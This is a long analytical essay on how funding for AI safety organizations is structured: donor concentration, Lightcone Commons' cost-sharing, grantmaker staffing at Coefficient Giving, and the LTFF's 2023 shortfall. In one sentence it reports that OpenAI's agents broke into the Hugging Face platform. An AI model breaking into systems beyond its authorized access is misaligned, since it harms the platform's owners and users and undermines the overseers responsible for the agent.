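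The example fits the funding explanation well, since Long was a capable founder and a little money from an unusual source helped him start. It also weakens the stronger claim that nobody can start an organization in a field the main donor has left. Judging how typical Long was would require a list of would-be founders who gave up, and nobody seems to have compiled one.

### Why each donor would rather pay last

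Donors who all like the same project can still leave it unfunded. Lightcone Commons contrasts them with investors, who want to enter a good company early because their money then buys a larger share of it. A charitable donor gets no shares. If someone else funds the project first, the donor gets the same benefit to the world and can spend the money on something only they care about, so every donor would rather go last.

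In a field with one very large donor, other donors can reasonably expect that donor to pay for anything obviously good. While donors wait to see what others will do, new organizations suffer most because they have no reserves to live on.

Habryka designed Lightcone Commons partly to solve this problem. Donors set a maximum funding level for each project, or choose evaluators whose rankings they trust, and the software divides the cost in proportion to how much each donor is giving in the round. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) gives the example of one donor who would fund a project up to $100,000 and another who would fund it up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000.

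If the first donor is giving away $10 million and the second $5 million, the first pays two-thirds of the shared part, about $66,700. The second pays the other $33,300 plus the last $50,000, or $83,300 in all. Neither saves money by waiting for the other, because both can see the proposed split before they commit. Either donor can also leave if they dislike the split.

For urgent cases, the platform lets donors give trusted grantors a budget for immediate grants. If a grantor gives a founder $10,000 and the next round awards the same project $50,000, the first $10,000 of that award goes back into the grantor's budget and the founder gets the remaining $40,000. Someone who takes the risk of funding a project first can therefore share the cost later with the people who waited.

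Habryka expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round. Tallinn tentatively offered $10 million if others matched it, and Moskovitz about $5 million. Their offers made up roughly 60 percent of the pledges. The rest came from the two anonymous donors, the LTFF, the ARM Fund and a couple of smaller donors. Lightcone Commons has since decided the round's grants.

This is still a concentrated group, but anyone on the platform can recommend any organization, and no donor or evaluator has a veto. Because Moskovitz participates, a team that Coefficient Giving's grantmakers have turned down might now get some of his money through an evaluator who disagrees with them, if he chooses to trust that evaluator.

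The platform may not do much to reduce deference. By default, evaluators can see one another's rankings, and donors can see nearly all the evaluations. Shared notes help people catch mistakes, but they also make it easy to copy a respected evaluator. A founder who makes a bad impression on that evaluator could lose several donors at once, much as before.

### After the first grant

Concentrated funding is most obviously dangerous to organizations that already exist. If a group gets 80 percent of its money from one donor and that donor does not renew, its other donors have to give five times as much to keep the budget the same. Few small donors can do that in the months before the money runs out. The main donor may leave simply because its priorities have changed, even if it is satisfied with the group's work.

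This fragility does not by itself mean that fewer organizations start. Most of the opportunities Todd listed in 2024 were existing organizations that could use more money. The Center for AI Safety was not receiving money from Open Philanthropy at the time, but SFF gave it $1.1 million and its political arm another $1.6 million. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had also received no recent Open Philanthropy grants and had enough money for the short term. These examples show that an organization can survive without its field's largest funder, but not how many people would have founded one if support had been easier to find.

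Fragile funding could still discourage potential founders. An engineer with a good job at an AI company may accept a year's seed grant but worry that one person will decide whether it is renewed. A participant in the 2023 discussion of funding said the uncertainty made it hard to plan for hiring, starting an organization or doing independent research. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, because funders receive no applications from people who stay in their jobs for this reason.

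Having several donors would reassure founders less if all of them could lose their money at the same time. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely leading AI companies were to lose something like 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter passed on Claude's estimate of 10 percent but would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz both had a lot of their wealth in AI, as do the OpenAI Foundation and the AI company employees whom many in the field hope will become donors.

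If he is right, adding employees of Anthropic and OpenAI to the list of donors would give founders more people to ask but little protection from a crash. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies is starting to depend on what those companies are worth. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds, to help investigate.

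A commenter on Chen's questions was less concerned, because safety funding might matter much less if AI had stalled. This is probably too optimistic about founding. Share prices can fall without research stopping, and existing models would still be in use. An organization that closed during the slump would also lose its staff, who would be hard to replace quickly even with new funding a few years later.

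Separate funders have tightened their standards at the same time before. Bergal (2023), one of the LTFF's managers, explained that the fund raised its bar at the end of 2022, when overall funding for its field fell. A founder who applied to several funders that winter would have found most of them more cautious than a year earlier, and applying to one more would have helped less than usual.

### What a large funder can do

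Concentration also has advantages for founders. Open Philanthropy took large early risks on Redwood Research and Apollo Research. If the LTFF manager was right that other institutions are cautious, they probably would not have taken the same risks. Dividing Good Ventures' money among ten cautious funders could have produced fewer new organizations.

A large funder can also help create founders. Open Philanthropy supported MATS, some of whose alumni went on to start organizations. It paid for scholarships and career changes too, and says some recipients later launched research organizations. Such spending takes years to produce results, so a small donor may reasonably prefer a project that produces them sooner.

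Dealing with one funder also saves time. Lightcone Commons says that in philanthropy generally, applicants often have to approach dozens of funders, each with its own requirements, and that an average application takes six months or more. Chen, who had applied to SFF several times for different projects, called its application the most complicated he had ever seen. A founder who gets a whole year's budget from one grantmaker avoids most of this and can spend the time hiring or doing research.

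Independent funders would also back more projects that nobody should fund. Suppose each funder has a 10 percent chance of mistakenly supporting a harmful proposal. With four independent funders, the chance that at least one supports it is about 34 percent (1 − 0.9⁴). This risk is serious in AI safety, where a careless project could spread dangerous knowledge or damage relations with lawmakers. It matters less for most training programs and research groups, which are most likely to fail by achieving little.

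Open Philanthropy learned the value of other funders from its own mistakes. In its October 2025 appeal, it admitted that it had been slow to notice how much more useful technical safety research was becoming as AI improved, and that it was trying to catch up. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been making grants in the area without waiting for it. This is good evidence that a second funder can see what the largest one misses, especially since it comes from the funder that made the mistake. But Open Philanthropy does not say in the appeal how many of the other fund's grants went to new organizations.

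As part of the appeal, Open Philanthropy offered advice to anyone who planned to give at least $250,000 a year. Its staff were already advising more than 20 donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety. This advice can bring money to groups that Good Ventures will not support, and it can give policy groups a wider set of donors. However, if the new donors mostly follow the same grantmakers' recommendations, a team those grantmakers have misjudged will be little better off.

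Donors who choose grantees themselves are more useful to such a team, and some have appeared. In autumn 2026, the Astralis Foundation worked with Macroscopic Ventures to run a request for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, with around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million, enough to start an organization, and applicants could expect a final decision within eight weeks. For founders outside the United States who did not want an American foundation as their main backer, this was the kind of alternative that Todd had found missing two years earlier.

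## The case that grantmakers' time is the limit

A founder with several funders to approach still needs someone at one of them to read and investigate the proposal. Some people think good plans often fail at this point. In their view, money is available, but proposals wait in a queue or are quickly rejected because grantmakers lack the time to find out whether they are good. Most of the evidence comes from Coefficient Giving's grantmakers, who know the workload best but were often recruiting when they described it.

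### What it takes to judge a new organization

In its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance work, which opened in 2024, Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers try to find out whether the plan could plausibly reduce catastrophic risk, what the applicants have achieved before and how well they make decisions under uncertainty. They also consider how the project could go wrong and whether the budget is reasonable, counting any time the project will take from other people.

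When an existing grantee asks for more money, the grantmaker already has much of the information needed to decide. Regular calls during the grant have covered what worked and what didn't, and these calls are central to Coefficient Giving's renewal decisions. A new organization has no results to discuss and no past spending to compare with its budget. The grantmaker has to guess from the founders' earlier work whether, for example, a good researcher can also manage ten people.

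The grantmaker must then convince someone more senior, who may never have met the founders. A grantmaker who left Coefficient Giving's AI governance team in early 2026 thought people overestimate how obvious the best grants are. A proposal can look clearly good to someone who has spent months on the subject and still puzzle the executive who has to approve it. Grantmakers also improve proposals, for example by asking for a larger budget for one part of the plan or making the second half of the money depend on reaching a milestone. These changes probably help new organizations most, but they take more of the grantmaker's time.

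In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that helping to create a new grantee takes far more labor per dollar at first than funding an existing one, though it can be more valuable later. If, for example, a $1.5 million seed grant takes 80 hours of a grantmaker's time and a $10 million renewal takes 40, the renewal moves $250,000 an hour and the seed grant about $19,000. A grantmaker under pressure to move money will tend to leave founders until last, even at a funder whose giving is growing fast.

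Investigations also take founders' time. Under Open Philanthropy's *Grant investigation policy*, some teams could compensate applicants they had questioned at length and then rejected. They would recommend up to $2,500 for the first 2 to 10 hours, and up to $250 for each hour after that.

### Cotra's year alone

In September 2023, Ajeya Cotra warned would-be founders not to expect easy money from Open Philanthropy. She was then the only person there who worked mainly on funding technical safety research, so a large grant to a new research lab would have been her responsibility. Two other teams made grants related to AI, one for governance and one for bringing people into the field, and Cotra thought all three teams were quite understaffed. Nobody worked under her yet. One person was due to join in October, and she expected to need several months to build a proper team.

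Cotra started making grants in November 2022, the month FTX collapsed. She spent her first few months entirely on applicants, mostly university researchers, who had been counting on FTX money. After that, she spent much of her time managing and renewing existing grants and considering proposals that Open Philanthropy's advisers had passed on to her. She tried to keep the rest for hiring and for deciding which research directions mattered most.

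She put off open calls for applications because she could not have kept up with the replies. A founder whom none of the advisers knew therefore had no obvious way to get a proposal to her, which was probably worse than a slow decision.

Cotra already set a higher bar for seed grants, and the shortage of time made her even more cautious. She was very uncertain about how to approach new research organizations, and senior staff at Open Philanthropy had not had time to work out a policy, so she had to think through each proposal from scratch.

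Her account surprised one reader, who pointed out that Open Philanthropy had been assessing AI safety grants for years and had given more than $300 million. Another reader recalled that Daniel Dewey had worked on AI risk grants there and had left before May 2021. If nobody replaced him until Cotra started, Open Philanthropy had no full-time technical grantmaker for about 18 months.

Open Philanthropy still funded new organizations during that gap and while Cotra worked alone. Redwood Research received most or all of its first $20 million in 2021 and 2022, and Apollo Research got its seed grant in June 2023. The staff shortage did not stop founders whom Open Philanthropy already knew well, such as Redwood's, but it was a greater risk for founders who needed a longer investigation.

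### The team grows

Open Philanthropy then looked for a senior outsider with long experience in technical AI safety, but the search failed. Peter Favaloro, who already worked there, took over the grants in late 2024, while Cotra moved to tracking what AI systems could do. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) admitted that the roughly $50 million committed to technical safety in 2024 was too little. He blamed the difficulty of hiring qualified senior people, but also disappointment with what earlier technical grants had achieved, which would have held back spending even with more grantmakers.

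In early 2025, the team ran the kind of open call that Cotra had postponed. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research offered about $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. It covered 21 research areas, from detecting AI systems that fake good behavior to theories of how models generalize. Applicants began with a 300-word summary and could expect an answer within two weeks. Decisions on full proposals were expected to take roughly two months.

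Grants ranged from $50,000 to $5 million, and founders were welcome to apply for seed money. But Open Philanthropy remained cautious about new organizations, as Cotra had been before she left the job, and warned founders that they would need more checks and face a higher bar than other applicants.

With the call's help, the team made more than 200 grants worth $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. Coefficient Giving had changed its approval process so that the team could decide faster. The letter does not give the number of applications or the figure most useful for this dispute, the number of grants that went to new organizations. The average grant was under $800,000, so many were probably for research projects, but a small organization can start on that amount.

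Mendel (2025), one of the team's grantmakers, wrote in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* that the team's headcount had tripled in a year and the number of grants had roughly tripled too. By then, three people were investigating grants. Mendel thought the grants were about as good as before, and that as large a share of them were among the very best.

This is some of the best evidence that staff time had been limiting grants. If good proposals had been the limit, the new grantmakers would have found less to fund or had to accept weaker projects. However, the team judged its own grants soon after making them, and its budget grew in the same year. The extra grants also may not have led to more organizations.

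Mendel gives one example of a grantmaker's time helping to start an organization. Jason Gross had asked him for $10,000 for computing in an experiment. Mendel talked to him several times, encouraged him to aim higher, and eventually gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to try to found something ambitious. They started Theorem, a company working on mathematical proofs that software does what it should. The startup program Y Combinator accepted it, and investors later gave it one of the highest valuations in its group. Gross and Agrawal said they would have been very unlikely to set such large goals without the grant.

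Quickly approving Gross's original request would have produced an experiment. Mendel's conversations with him took more time, but they led Gross to found Theorem. Because Theorem is a company and Mendel chose the story himself, it shows that this can happen but not how often.

### The governance call closes

The AI governance team, by contrast, received more applications through its open call than it could handle. In October 2024, Coefficient Giving, still under its old name, announced that strong applications had overwhelmed its staff. It kept the call open but raised the bar because of the workload, and said it would now reject some proposals that it would previously have considered further.

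When staff ration their time this way, applicants cannot easily tell a shortage of grantmakers from a shortage of good ideas, because both lead to rejections and this team usually gave no feedback at the first stage. Outsiders who looked only at the results would have seen a funder with plenty of money and few proposals that met its bar.

The call closed on January 25, 2026, so that staff could spend more time on active grantmaking. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the team, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that he would rather have had enough staff for both.

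The closure probably harmed founders less than it seems, because the call had never been a good route for many of them. New organizations with several goals were usually out of scope, though a narrow project could sometimes get money to set up its own organization. Founders with their own plans still lost a public way to apply, while people whom Muehlhauser's team approached gained a better chance. Berger saw a danger in this approach and warned in his letter against funders who think they have all the answers and treat grantees almost like subcontractors.

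### How much money each grantmaker handles

The former governance grantmaker estimated in March 2026 that between 30 and 60 people in the world, counted as full-time staff, were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He called the estimate low-confidence and said it had taken him 20 minutes. Including program leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs would raise it to perhaps 70 to 90. He expected these funders to direct more than $1 billion in 2026:

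$1 billion ÷ 60 ≈ $17 million per grantmaker

$1 billion ÷ 30 ≈ $33 million per grantmaker

Manifund's list of funders shows about 110 staff in mid-2026, 70 of them at Coefficient Giving, and the funders expected to give about $1.8 billion that year. That is about $16 million per staff member, close to the low end of his range. The figure is rough because the list counts some money twice and not everyone on it investigates grants.

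These figures measure dollars and don't show how much time grantmakers have for new founders. In 2026, Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which they had funded for years. A grantmaker could reach $33 million with one such renewal and never talk to a new founder. To move the same amount in seed grants the size of Apollo's, that person would have to complete about 21 investigations in a year. Coefficient Giving says an investigation usually takes one to three months, though several can overlap. Grantmakers may also have only part of their time for investigations, as the former governance grantmaker spent about a third of his on other work, such as advising grantees and hiring.

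His experience is stronger evidence than his estimate. At Coefficient Giving, he regularly saw proposals that might have passed the bar get rejected or wait too long, mostly because there were too few people to evaluate them. His team also kept getting promising ideas for new projects that nobody had time to explore. He didn't say how many of the rejected or delayed proposals came from new organizations. He was moving to another funder, Astralis, and wanted more people to become grantmakers, which may have influenced his account, but he was describing problems he had seen himself.

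He suspected that the problem was growing. He worked out from archived staff lists that the number of people running Coefficient Giving's programs on catastrophic risks had grown by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. Coefficient Giving reported that its spending on technical AI safety, security and building the field doubled in 2025 alone and was on course to nearly triple in 2026.

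### Whether the funder could have hired more people

Linch Zhang, the LTFF manager who thought smaller funders took their cues from Open Philanthropy, was less sure in 2023 that staff time was what limited Open Philanthropy's grantmaking. He knew Cotra was working alone, but wasn't convinced that Open Philanthropy was trying very hard to hire. He also noticed that some people there had moved on to other projects, including its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, though they could presumably have made good AI safety grants. Open Philanthropy might have preferred to save its money until it had a clearer strategy.

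Later events partly support him. Open Philanthropy did search for a senior hire, but the search failed. But Berger admitted that disappointment with past grants had slowed the work, which suggests that building the team had not been urgent. The former governance grantmaker thought Coefficient Giving had probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly.

By late 2025, Coefficient Giving was clearly trying to hire more grantmakers. Mendel wanted three or four more technical grantmakers and doubted that enough candidates would meet the bar. When he got his own offer about a year earlier, he was the only candidate left, and nobody else would have been hired if he had refused. In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving tried to hire more than ten grantmakers and generalists across its work on AI and biological risks. Muehlhauser reported that it had extended the deadline because too few people had applied.

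Mendel gives several reasons for the shortage. The team wants people who could succeed as researchers, and most of them would rather do research. People who know the field well usually have jobs they like, and some strong researchers lack other skills that grantmaking requires. He expected to lower hiring standards slightly, but thought lowering them a lot would do lasting damage.

Muehlhauser's team has hired several people straight from university who were soon directing large amounts of money, but it can absorb only so many newcomers before it needs more managers. The former governance grantmaker also thought funders had good reason to be careful about hiring juniors, because a manager can check a researcher's paper before it goes out but has trouble quickly checking whether a new grantmaker has misjudged a founder.

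Pay is another obstacle to hiring grantmakers. Berger wrote that some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies, and that Coefficient Giving was considering changes to make its pay more competitive, though it would not match the companies' pay. A funder that directs $1 billion a year could afford to pay grantmakers much more. The shortage is real, but it depends partly on the salary offered and the standard candidates must meet.

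The writer Scott Alexander raised a different objection in a comment on Muehlhauser's post. Muehlhauser had written that when he hired one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually went unspent for another year. Alexander replied that he could name five organizations, including Apollo and the evaluation group METR, that could each use another $10 million well. He added that SFF recruits people, sometimes including him, for a month or two, and that they use common sense to direct millions of dollars to groups like these. If that works, he couldn't see why Coefficient Giving needed more specialists to do it.

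Muehlhauser replied that some good organizations were waiting in the queue, and that his team could not recheck every recent grantee every few months. But he also mentioned groups that wanted other donors and groups whose extra work fell below the funding bar, and more staff would not close those funding gaps. He argued that SFF mostly responds to applications, whereas his team spends much of its time on strategy and recruiting founders, which takes longer. Alexander's examples were all existing organizations with work he could judge. Common sense helps less in judging an unknown founder, so Alexander's objection is stronger for renewals than for new organizations.

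A shortage of staff time alone also doesn't easily explain the higher bar for seed grants. Cotra set it when she was working by herself, and the technical team kept it in 2025 after more people had joined. Her reason was that young founders' organizations often ran into complications. That reason would still apply with more staff, who could have investigated more founders and still rejected most of them.

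By 2026, Coefficient Giving had become much more eager to start new organizations, and its Project Tailwind invited founders directly. It had more staff, but it also had more money and expected powerful AI sooner. Berger's letter describes the value of organizations that could use large sums in 2027 and 2028, a reason for starting them that has little to do with how busy grantmakers are.

### Grantmakers who might have been founders

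Coefficient Giving wants grantmakers who can see what the field lacks, judge people well and persuade others to act. Founders need much the same skills. The former governance grantmaker thought starting and growing ambitious organizations was probably even more neglected than grantmaking. He considered the choice nearly even for someone who could either found an organization or join a funder in a senior role.

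When a founder becomes a grantmaker, the effect on the number of new organizations depends on whether teams or grantmakers' time is scarcer. Suppose 8 teams are ready in a given year, grantmakers have time for 5, and money is plentiful, so 5 organizations start. If one founder had given up their project to become a grantmaker who could handle 3 more teams, 7 teams would be ready, grantmakers would have time for 8, and 7 organizations would start. But if grantmakers already had time for all 8 teams, the same move would cut the number from 8 to 7.

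Mendel's work with Theorem suggests that a grantmaker can also increase the number of teams, which would make the move more worthwhile. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a fellowship that tries to train people for this. Its fellows work as junior grantmakers and may help plan new organizations. Some could later found one themselves, knowing better than most applicants what funders want.

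The competition for staff extends beyond AI safety. *Building the Talent Market to Meet New Philanthropic Ambitions* (Sharp, 2026) describes funders with new AI wealth recruiting people with technical and program skills from nonprofits, at salaries those nonprofits cannot match. A young AI safety group could receive a grant and then lose its best manager to a funder.

### More staff, faster rules or delegated budgets

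More grantmakers would shorten the queue and leave more time to look for founders. They would help most if they knew subjects that the current staff don't. Mendel thinks his team often neglects an area because nobody has the time or expertise to tell good proposals from bad. A colleague said the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in interpretability and theory without Mendel.

One researcher who had criticized Coefficient Giving partly changed his mind after three calls with its staff. He now thought the organization could fund work on what he considered the hardest parts of alignment, but that most of its grantmakers did not understand those parts well enough to select that work. If he is right, a founder with that kind of agenda needs a grantmaker who understands it, and hiring more grantmakers who don't might make no difference.

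Faster procedures have the same effect as hiring more grantmakers when they reduce the hours spent on each grant. In 2026, Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations and cut steps from its approvals. It approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, to start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The decision came 12 days after the first conversation.

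This shows that a new organization does not have to wait months, but Tsimerman was unusually easy to check. Coefficient Giving cut delays most for grants that were clearly above its bar. A founder with no reputation will seldom seem clearly above the bar after one conversation, so rules that speed up decisions could help well-known founders most. They may still help unknown founders indirectly if grantmakers use the time saved on harder cases.

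Delegated budgets let staff make grants without full approval from their managers. An older policy described in Coefficient Giving's *Our Grantmaking So Far* allowed staff to make up to 10 percent of their grants this way, after some basic checks for risk. For a grantmaker moving $25 million a year, that would be $2.5 million, enough for an Apollo-sized seed grant and a smaller one. This would help a founder who had convinced the grantmaker but not the grantmaker's boss, though it wouldn't help one whose proposal the grantmaker had no time to read.

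Giving budgets to people outside the organization could ease the shortage of grantmakers' time. The researcher who had criticized Coefficient Giving sent it a list of about ten people he thought would make good grantmakers. Many of them did not want to leave their research but were interested in a program that would let them award grants alongside it. SFF already uses part-time judges, and Lightcone Commons pays its evaluators.

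Berger is skeptical of doing this more widely. He argued in his letter that moving grantmakers from Coefficient Giving's payroll to a grantee's is not necessarily much more efficient. That is a good argument against hiring the same full-time people elsewhere, but a weaker one against using researchers who would never become full-time grantmakers. These researchers would add to the hours spent on grantmaking, and they could judge technical plans that the current staff find difficult to assess. They would also make some bad grants. With only a few hours a week, a researcher would probably find it easier to choose a promising founder than to stay in touch through the first year, when new organizations tend to need the most help.

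## The case that the money shortage of 2022–2023 stopped new organizations

A fund with enough grantmakers can still turn founders away if it runs out of money. In July 2023, the LTFF had about $993,000 in reserve after spending roughly $1 million a month that spring. Open Philanthropy had raised its funding bar a few months earlier. Some grantmakers were turning away projects they wanted to fund, which supports the view that a lack of money limited the number of new organizations. But the LTFF, which had the worst shortage, mainly supported individuals, so the effect on new organizations is harder to establish.

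### What changed after FTX collapsed

FTX's founder gave money through the FTX Future Fund, which closed when the exchange collapsed in November 2022. In *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, Skoglund and Jona (2023) estimate that funding fell short of expectations by several hundred million dollars a year as a result. AI safety would have received only part of that money.

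The collapse also left more people looking for funding. One participant in a 2023 discussion thought FTX's low bar for funding had encouraged many people to start projects or join the field, and that they still needed support after the money disappeared. Some grantees never received what FTX had promised them. Others were afraid to spend what they had received in case they had to give it back.

Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for AI safety, biosecurity and related work while it decided how far to raise its bar. Its staff ranked nearly all its grants in these areas from the previous 18 months, along with some of FTX's, into tiers. Karnofsky (2023) announced in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* that Open Philanthropy would fund anything as good as a grant in the top four tiers, which held about 40 percent of its past grantmaking by dollars. Including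 the fifth tier brought the share to about 70 percent, but Open Philanthropy would fund work at that level only under certain conditions. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55 percent of the past grantmaking would still qualify.

However, he expected total spending in these areas to stay flat or rise. The bar rose partly because more good projects were competing for Open Philanthropy's money, so a higher bar did not necessarily mean fewer grants.

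The conditions on the fifth tier were probably hardest on new organizations. Open Philanthropy wanted these grants to take little time to investigate, and it was wary of implying long-term support because it might raise the bar again. New organizations usually need a long investigation and hope for a renewal. A borderline research project that would end after a year had a better chance than a borderline organization that would need more money after that.

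Uncertainty about the funding bar may also have discouraged founders. A commenter from Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator later renamed Ambitious Impact, said that not knowing what Open Philanthropy would fund made the incubator more hesitant to start organizations in these areas. The commenter had also seen uncertainty about future funding put off potential founders. This is direct evidence that funding affected decisions to start organizations, but it comes from one person and concerns the lack of clear criteria as much as the amount of money.

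The LTFF also raised its bar at the end of 2022. In *April 2023*, a report on 16 months of the fund's grants, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) calculated that 28 percent of the grants it had made earlier in 2022 would have failed the new bar. Meanwhile, applications rose from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. By July 2023, the fund's managers had also put on hold roughly the lowest-rated 40 percent of the grants that passed the new bar. If the quality of applications had stayed the same, only about 43 of every 100 grants like those made earlier in 2022 would have gone ahead without delay (0.72 × 0.60 ≈ 0.43).

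### How short the LTFF was

In August 2023, Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants to the LTFF with an offer to match donations. For six months, it would add $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. It made the same offer to the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund that supports the effective altruism community. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (May 2023)* records the last fixed support before the change, $3.37 million for the two funds and their operating costs.

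Parikh (2023), in *EA Funds organisational update*, wrote that Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) both wanted the fund to be more independent, especially after the FTX Future Fund closed. The LTFF's chair also worked at Open Philanthropy and was about to step down from the fund. Both hoped that small projects would come to rely less on a single funder and that people would feel freer to disagree with it. Parikh did not give a lack of money at Open Philanthropy as the reason.

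The match could have brought the LTFF more money than the old arrangement, but only if individuals gave much more than usual. In 2022, the fund paid out roughly $12 million, and Open Philanthropy provided 40 percent of its money, or about $2.4 million every six months. Under the match, the fund expected only $1.4 million from Open Philanthropy unless donations rose. The match was meant to make funding less concentrated, but it risked making the shortage worse in the short run.

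Later that month, Zhang and Parikh (2023) estimated the fund's shortfall in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*. The fund wanted $6.2 million, enough to give out $1 million a month for six months and contribute $200,000 to operating costs. Based on past trends, Zhang and Parikh expected about $700,000 from individuals. Open Philanthropy would add $1.4 million, leaving the fund $4.1 million short.

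If the match had no limit, each extra dollar from an individual would have brought in three, and about $1.37 million in new donations would have closed the gap. But $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy covered only the first $1.75 million in donations. The $700,000 that the fund already expected would use up part of that, leaving a match for the next $1.05 million:

$1.05 million from individuals + $2.1 million from Open Philanthropy = $3.15 million

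$4.1 million − $3.15 million = $0.95 million still needed, with no match

Individuals therefore had to give about $2 million more than expected ($1.05 million + $0.95 million), for a total of nearly four times their usual amount. In the announcement at the start of August, Parikh had asked for only $1.27 million more. Parikh had left out the operating costs and overlooked the cap, which alone would have raised the amount needed to about $1.78 million.

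The $6.2 million target depended on the managers' own view of which projects were worth funding. They agreed that good projects were waiting, but they did not all want to raise that much. Oliver Habryka, then one of the managers, thought the next $1.3 million, including matching money, would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker, but he was unsure about the value of raising more than about $2 million. Another manager, Lawrence Chan, wanted to fund between a third and a half of a batch of AI safety applications he had reviewed, and thought the fund could use another $2 million to $3 million.

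The most urgent part of the shortage ended quickly. By September 13, the LTFF had received or been firmly promised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match. Zhang no longer thought it would be very short of money over the next six months, although it could still make good use of more.

### Half the acceptance rate

The fund's acceptance rate fell by about half between its report on January 2022 to April 2023 (Bergal and colleagues) and its report on the next 11 months (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues). Both reports give the rate with and without desk rejections, which are applications that the managers turned down without a full evaluation.

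| | January 2022–April 2023 | May 2023–March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, including desk rejections | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Acceptance rate, excluding desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Grants paid per month | about 20 | about 13 |
| Money paid per month | about $760,000 | about $490,000 |

The two reports use the same labels, so the figures to compare are 37.4 percent and 19.3 percent. The reports also show that heavier screening did not cause the drop, because desk rejections fell from about 25 percent of applications to 19 percent.

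The earlier acceptance rate is harder to check. Zhang and colleagues give full counts for the later period, with 159 of 825 applications accepted. Bergal and colleagues give only percentages and monthly averages, which imply about 1,190 applications. Accepting 37.4 percent of those would have produced about 445 grants, far more than the 327 the fund paid. Bergal and colleagues may have left out applications that were withdrawn or still awaiting a decision. Dividing grants paid by all applications gives about 27 percent for the earlier period and 17 percent (141 of 825) for the later one. The fall is smaller on this measure, but still large.

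An increase in applications could explain the fund's lower acceptance rate, but not why the number of grants per month fell by more than a third. Zhang and colleagues say the fund repeatedly raised its bar during 2023 because it was short of cash.

The managers' limited time probably mattered too. Habryka estimated that the LTFF made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff. Zhang (2023) explained in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* that the lack of money made this problem worse. The managers held some grants while they waited for donations and looked for other funders, and Zhang was spending time on fundraising that could have gone to applicants. Half of applicants heard back within about a month, but the average wait was around two months.

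Bad experiences with funders can also contribute to the closure of existing organizations. A commenter on Parikh's announcement wrote that dealing with EA Funds as an applicant was a significant part of their decision to shut down AI Safety Support, a group that helped people enter the field. The commenter did not say whether the trouble was money, delays or something else.

### A shortage in some places

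By July 2023, people outside the LTFF had noticed the change. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whose work the LTFF was funding at the time, had heard for years that grantmakers had more money than good projects. In *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, Wentworth (2023) reported that this had reversed in the previous month or two. He said he was mostly passing on casual conversations with grantmakers and did not know whether the shortage would last.

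One of his examples was Lightspeed Grants, a new program that, he had heard, received far more promising applications than it could fund. It received about 600 applications, and the Nonlinear Network, another new program, received about 500. Skoglund and Jona warned that these numbers did not prove a funding gap, because nobody outside the programs knew how many of the rejected applications were good enough to fund. Some projects may also have applied to both programs, and the totals combine new organizations with individuals looking for a stipend.

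Other funders were giving more. Skoglund and Jona reported that SFF gave roughly $18 million in 2022 and $21 million in the first half of 2023, with another $9 million to $21 million expected by the end of the year. They also counted five new grantmaking bodies in 2023. Four of these were committing a total of $8.5 million to $9.7 million, though some of that money might have reached the field without them. But Skoglund and Jona thought the main funders connected to effective altruism would probably spend less on AI safety in 2023 than in 2022. Stephen McAleese, who had compiled figures on the field's funding, projected a 30 percent fall, but they suspected he had underestimated Open Philanthropy's giving.

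An applicant could therefore face a serious shortage even if the field as a whole did not. Zhang thought the LTFF's bar had risen above Open Philanthropy's by the summer, so the LTFF was turning down projects that might have passed at the larger funder. But an LTFF manager who also worked at Open Philanthropy estimated that only about 10 percent of the LTFF's stronger applicants had applied to both. Habryka expected that if the rest applied to Open Philanthropy, most would either wait many months or be told that it had no time to evaluate them and that they should try funders like the LTFF.

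Open Philanthropy had the money to cover the LTFF's gap without evaluating each project itself. A $4.1 million grant would have been less than half the $10.7 million it recommended for Redwood Research in 2022. It offered matching funds instead because it wanted the LTFF to find other supporters. The shortage of small grants therefore came partly from how funders divided up the work, not only from the total amount of money.

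### Individuals came before organizations

The LTFF's shortage could have directly stopped many new organizations only if the fund would have spent much of the missing money on them. But Zhang expected the fund to spend even doubled donations first on individual researchers and existing grantees.

The applicants waiting for money in August 2023 fit this description. Habryka attributed part of the shortage to the many MATS participants who wanted to continue research they had begun in the program. He thought their applications were better than usual and could not wait long. Most of the grants that Zhang and colleagues list for the following months are also for individuals, typically a stipend for a few months of research or study.

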